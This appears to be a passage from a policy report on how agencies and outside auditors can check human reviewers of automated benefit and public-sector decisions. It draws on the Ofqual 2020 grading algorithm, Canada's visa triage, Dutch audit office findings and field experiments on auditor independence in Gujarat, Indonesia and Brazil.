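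Managers can also turn monitoring against people who complain, as the docket clerk in Huntington said hers did after ignoring her warnings about Daugherty.

### Reports from colleagues

Colleagues notice things that no log records, such as a reviewer who always takes one broker's calls in the car park. A 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, an American professional body, covered 1,921 fraud cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The study includes only detected frauds, so it can't show how many colleagues noticed a fraud and didn't report it.

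People are more likely to report a colleague if the report goes to someone outside their line of management who has to reply by a fixed date and can reverse any retaliation. Anonymity helps less in a small team. If somebody reports one of Dallow's three reviewers for something that only the team could have seen, the accused has two suspects, whereas there could be 99 in an office of 100.

Job security also matters. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a February 2026 US rule that makes certain career posts "at-will" and removes the usual procedures and appeals against dismissal. The posts belong to a category called "Policy/Career", so most reviewers probably don't hold one, but a senior official who decides whether to act on a report might.

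An agency shouldn't take a lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not file objections because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences, and the same is surely true of staff. The agency could ask reviewers in an anonymous survey whether they know where to report a colleague and would dare to.

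Reports can also be mistaken or spiteful, so the agency needs a way to check them without ruining an innocent reviewer's reputation. It could mix 300 of the accused reviewer's approvals with other reviewers' approvals and have someone from another office decide all the cases again, without knowing whom the report concerned. This would show whether the accused wrongly approves cases more often than the others, though it might not prove bribery. The rest of the office would not need to know about the report.

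## External audit and the independence of auditors

An agency's own checks on its reviewers help only if its managers want to know the results. In Huntington, the managers had reason not to want to know, since Daugherty's approvals helped them earn pay rises. An external audit doesn't depend on the managers' goodwill, but outside auditors can miss just as much if they lack the means to do the job.

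### What an outside auditor needs

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether Ruth Dallow's agency refuses people it ought to pay. The auditor first needs a legal mandate to examine the agency without an invitation, and it has to cover the reviewers as well as the software. Britain's National Audit Office is in a strong position here. It scrutinises public spending for Parliament, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons and independent of the government, according to its *Transparency Report 2024-25* (2025).

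The auditor also needs access to case files and logs. A summary of Dallow's case would read "income mismatch, refused", which looks proper. The payslips are only in the file, and only the log could show whether the reviewer opened them. Auditors who rely on what officials tell them may approve something they should have stopped, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did with Robodebt.

The audit team needs someone who can test the model and someone who knows the scheme's rules, such as how it treats late holiday pay. One person can rarely do both. The team's funding should come from a source the agency doesn't control. Otherwise, the agency can punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the budget or hiring somebody else.

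Finally, the agency must be required to respond to the audit. Some auditors can only publish their findings and hope that parliament or the press takes an interest, while some regulators can order an agency to stop. Public approval of the kind Green proposes would also give findings more force if the audit came before the vote.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, had about five months to replace that summer's exams. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to fit each school's past results. This lowered about 39% of A-level grades. A good pupil could lose a university place because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. Four days after the results came out, the government abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' grades.

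Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and its membership was disputed. Ashby and Witherspoon, writing for the Royal Statistical Society on 14 August 2020, complained that too few members were independent of the government and the exam regulators. The society had offered two statisticians, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, which would have lasted five years according to Tes' *Exams crisis*. Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* reports that they would not sign and Ofqual turned down the offer.

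The two sides disagreed about what the agreement prohibited. The society accepted that members should keep quiet about individual schools and draft models, but it read the terms as also preventing its statisticians from commenting on the final choice of model for some years. Ofqual (2020) replied that anyone could comment on the model, provided they disclosed no confidential information from the group. Even on Ofqual's reading, joining the group would have added little to what the statisticians could say in public. For example, they could not have cited a confidential test in which the model did badly.

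Ofqual also consulted the exam boards, but not the public, on the details of its final model, according to Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020). This was partly excusable because Ofqual had to design the system at short notice, as Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) acknowledged, and because schools that knew the exact formula might have worked out their pupils' grades before results day. But Ofqual could have avoided the second problem by letting a few outsiders see the tests and publish their objections on results day.

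An outside body reviewed the algorithms only afterwards. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020) examined how well the algorithms suited their purpose and how far Ofqual and its counterparts had developed and explained them in a way that supported public confidence. The regulator said it did not want to apportion blame. Such a review can improve the next model, but the pupils needed somebody who could object in July.

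### Canada's visa triage

Canada requires more documentation before a system starts. Its immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically. Officers handle all refusals and make the final decision on every application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the two published documents meant to hold the system to account.

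The department completed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about its own system. It has 65 questions about risks, only nine of which ask for a long answer, and 41 about precautions. The score put the system on the second of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, so a department has a reason to choose the milder answer when the right answer is unclear. The department rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the software never refuses anyone. It also described bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but repeatedly noted that many of these materials were not public.

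The other document is a peer review by the National Research Council, another federal body. Its reviewers had relevant skills and examined the software in some depth, but they dealt mainly with the modelling and not with how officers decide. They praised the choice of a decision tree, a type of model whose rules a person can read, and suggested trying more complex models as well. The department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

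An outside auditor would still have much to find out. Officers don't see the rules behind the triage, which should reduce their deference to the software. But when the software has approved someone's eligibility, an officer may reopen the question only if they find something that affects it. How often officers do this would be a good test of the human check, but outsiders can't calculate it without the override log.

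Das and colleagues also read applicants' discussions on Reddit. Those about visitor visas covered reasons for refusal, delays, and when and how to apply. One post describes a man who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He reported having C$1,500, but the refusal letter cited insufficient finances. Reddit posts aren't representative, and an officer, not the software, made this decision. Still, a peer review of the model would never examine a decision like this one.

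### What audit offices have found

National audit offices are more independent than either of these reviewers, and the Dutch one has done some of the most detailed work. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms against a list of basic requirements and found that six did not meet them all. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, and it had no agreement with its contractor about who was responsible for what.

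One of the nine resembles the system in Dallow's office. It pays housing benefit automatically when an application meets all the conditions and sends unclear applications to an official. The Court found weaknesses in the general controls on its computer systems. Six of the nine organisations also did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which is more worrying where bribery is concerned because someone like Mulla could do a lot of damage there.

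The Court chose these nine partly because they carried high risks, so two thirds is not an estimate of the failure rate across government. In 2023 the Court told parliament that it could not give such an estimate because no central list of algorithms existed. Its survey *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) asked 70 organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, current and past. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% were in the public register. The Court also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, a problem that Canada's questionnaire shares.

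The Court examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). At that rate, it would need about 144 years to examine all 433 systems. It can choose the riskiest, but most agencies can safely assume it won't examine their systems soon.

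The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch Court of Audit, recently chose to audit iTrechter, which Dutch police use to search number-plate camera data for suspicious patterns. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (2026) covers 48 possible risks, most of which the police controlled well or partly, but they had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. About half of the search profiles that the Court examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data they used, according to its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The Court also saw a risk in how the police managed access to iTrechter, because the system had few administrators.

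This audit came closer than the others to examining human judgement. When iTrechter flags a car, officers decide from experience whether to follow it up. The Court wanted to know what came of these decisions, but the police team it studied had not recorded how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those led to anything.

Auditors elsewhere have found similar problems. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the supplier of an identity-checking service that uses facial recognition had tested it on a sample that was too small and did not represent the province's population, and that the ministry had not dealt with gaps in the supplier's reports. In the Netherlands, Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Risicobeheersing bij gebruik algoritmes moet beter* (2025) concluded that city staff did not follow the city's guidelines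 on algorithms well enough. iTnews' *ATO's AI models draw deep scrutiny* reports that Australia's auditor-general examined the tax office's models for checking expense claims, and that questions arose about their design and explainability.

In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 national audit offices compared how well their governments had prepared for AI, using more than 92 questions about matters such as budgets, security and staff. They did not set out to test individual algorithms. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. Audit offices presumably have to compete for the same people, and usually can't match a technology company's pay.

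The auditors who made these findings checked documents, data, controls and sometimes models, but did not measure how many wrong outputs an official would catch. An audit office could measure this by planting cases with known errors, or by deciding a sample of closed cases again. The Australian National Audit Office may come closer to this in *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, an audit whose proposed criteria include whether automated benefit decisions go through suitable quality assurance.

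### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a skilled auditor with good access may have a reason to please the body under audit. The best evidence on this comes from a study of pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, which did not involve automated decisions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

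Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions on three visits a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence over a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price, among plants that reported one, was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

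The experiment covered 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system, and a randomly chosen 233 got a new one with four parts:

1. Assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. Payment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
3. Backchecks. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
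4. Accuracy pay. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also measured pollution at some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Their readings showed that 29% of audits under that system had falsely reported emissions below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to raise suspicion than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

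The auditors' characters don't seem to explain the difference. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully on plants that had not chosen it than on plants that had. The three-year limit had apparently done little to prevent the less truthful reporting. A firm that must leave one client after three years still wants other clients to hear that it is lenient, which is a reason for caution about Laux's proposal for limited terms.

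About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so more truthful reports put the worst offenders at greater risk of those penalties. If the regulator had ignored those reports, more honest auditing might not have reduced pollution.

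The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. A higher fee without backchecks would leave auditors free to take side payments, and backchecks are a weak incentive if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor. There is some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay added to the effect. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

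### Audits of roads and town halls

Two other well-known studies measured whether audits reduce corruption itself. They are also about people spending public money, not about automated decisions.

Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for a randomly chosen group to be told in advance that they would be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. Knowing that an audit was certain reduced the share of spending that went missing from roughly 28% to 20%. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average.

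About a fifth of the money disappeared even though everyone knew that auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, not proof of theft, so officials may have expected to escape punishment. Project officials' relatives also got more of the jobs in the audited villages, which suggests that auditing for one kind of abuse may push officials towards another.

Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) studied a Brazilian programme that chose towns for audit by public lottery. Some towns were drawn more than once, so the researchers could compare towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%. Olken found a much larger effect of eight percentage points, or nearly 30% of the missing money, but he measured how officials behave when they know an audit is coming, while the Brazilian study measured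 how much of the effect remains years after one.

In Brazil, an audit also raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the fall in corruption to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. As in Gujarat, the audits seem to have worked because people could face consequences afterwards.

### What carries over to human review

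The way Gujarat chose and paid its auditors would be easy enough to copy. A central body could collect a fee from every agency that uses scoring software, assign each agency an auditor at random and pay the auditor a flat rate. The body would need a reasonable number of auditors to choose from, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only three firms can examine a benefits model, and all of them also sell advice to its supplier, random assignment will do very little to make the audit independent.

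Backchecks might even be easier than in Gujarat. Pollution changes from day to day, so the second measurement never covers exactly the same conditions as the first. Dallow's payslips won't change, so a second auditor can decide her claim again on the same evidence, provided the agency has kept the version of the model and a record of what the reviewer saw. Factories also knew when their auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but an auditor can choose claims that are already closed, when it is too late for reviewers to take more care over them.

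Gujarat's readings just under the limit suggest another test. In Dallow's office, claims that score below 0.70 go straight to payment. If brokers or staff have learned how to adjust the inputs, an unusual number of claims will score 0.68 or 0.69. An auditor who has the scores of all claims, including those no reviewer saw, can check for this in an afternoon. The cluster may have an innocent explanation, such as a common type of household that scores 0.68, so the auditor would still have to open some of the files.

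It is harder to check an audit of refusals than an audit of chimney dust or road gravel, because no instrument can measure whether a refusal was fair. Suppose an auditor reports that 2% of refusals were wrong, and a backcheck of 100 refusals finds eight wrong ones. If the errors are matters of fact, such as what someone earned, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times, so the auditor was probably careless or dishonest. If the claims turn on judgements about which honest experts disagree 10% of the time, the same gap does not show that the auditor was at fault.

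A sample of decisions will miss some harm, such as that done to a tenant who gave up before applying or who lost a flat while waiting for an appeal. An auditor could interview former claimants, but that is slower and less precise than digging up a road. The effects found in Gujarat and Indonesia are therefore a better guide to audits of facts and payments than to audits of fairness or discretion.

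### Which body should do it

Four kinds of body could audit human review, and they differ in more than independence.

| | Independence from the agency | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | High, usually answers to parliament | Usually a legal right to files and staff | Months per audit, few systems a year |
| Data protection authority | High in law, but often depends on the government for its budget | In the EU, a legal right to personal data and premises | Often slow to investigate, but can order a stop |
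| Court | Very high | What the parties disclose or a judge orders | Often years, and only if somebody sues |
| Paid private auditor | Low if the agency or supplier chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks or months |

Courts have the most authority but tend to rule late. In 2014, Dutch officials devised SyRI, a system for identifying likely benefit fraudsters. Judges in The Hague ruled in 2020 that it conflicted with human rights and privacy law, according to Dutch News' *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The state had not disclosed the risk model, and the court counted this against it. The ruling makes secrecy risky for an agency, but only when someone has the money and patience to sue.

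Data protection authorities can start investigations themselves, but they oversee every organisation that handles personal data, and their warnings don't always change much. The Dutch authority said in its annual report for 2023 that government agencies were still widely using ill-considered, discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

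Courts and data protection authorities are likely to hear about wrongful refusals, but seldom about approvals obtained through bribery. Those approvals cost the public money, and audit offices normally look for such losses, so an audit office is the most likely of the four to look for a reviewer like Daugherty.

Even a determined outsider learns little without legal access. Australia's information commissioner tried to determine from public sources which agencies used automated decision-making, but could not tell for 17 of them (74%), according to OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*. Eticas had the same difficulty establishing VioGén's agreement rate in Spain. But inspectors close to the government can still be critical. In February 2026, Dutch justice inspectors exposed errors in the algorithms the probation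 service used to assess the risk of reoffending, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

Private auditors could make up for the audit offices' lack of capacity if the audited agency did not choose them. This takes money as well as good rules, as England's experience with council accounts shows. From 2018, a central company, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chose the financial auditors for nearly all English councils and set their fees. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only about 1% of that year's audits, partly because there were too few auditors.

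An audit of Dallow's office would be affordable. If an outside auditor needs half an hour per claim and charges £60 an hour, re-deciding 300 closed claims would cost £9,000, and having someone else recheck 20% of them would add £1,800. The national audit office could hold the money and choose the auditor by lot. The auditor should pick the claims from the complete log, including those paid automatically without review, because an agency that picks its own sample can leave out claims it doesn't want examined.
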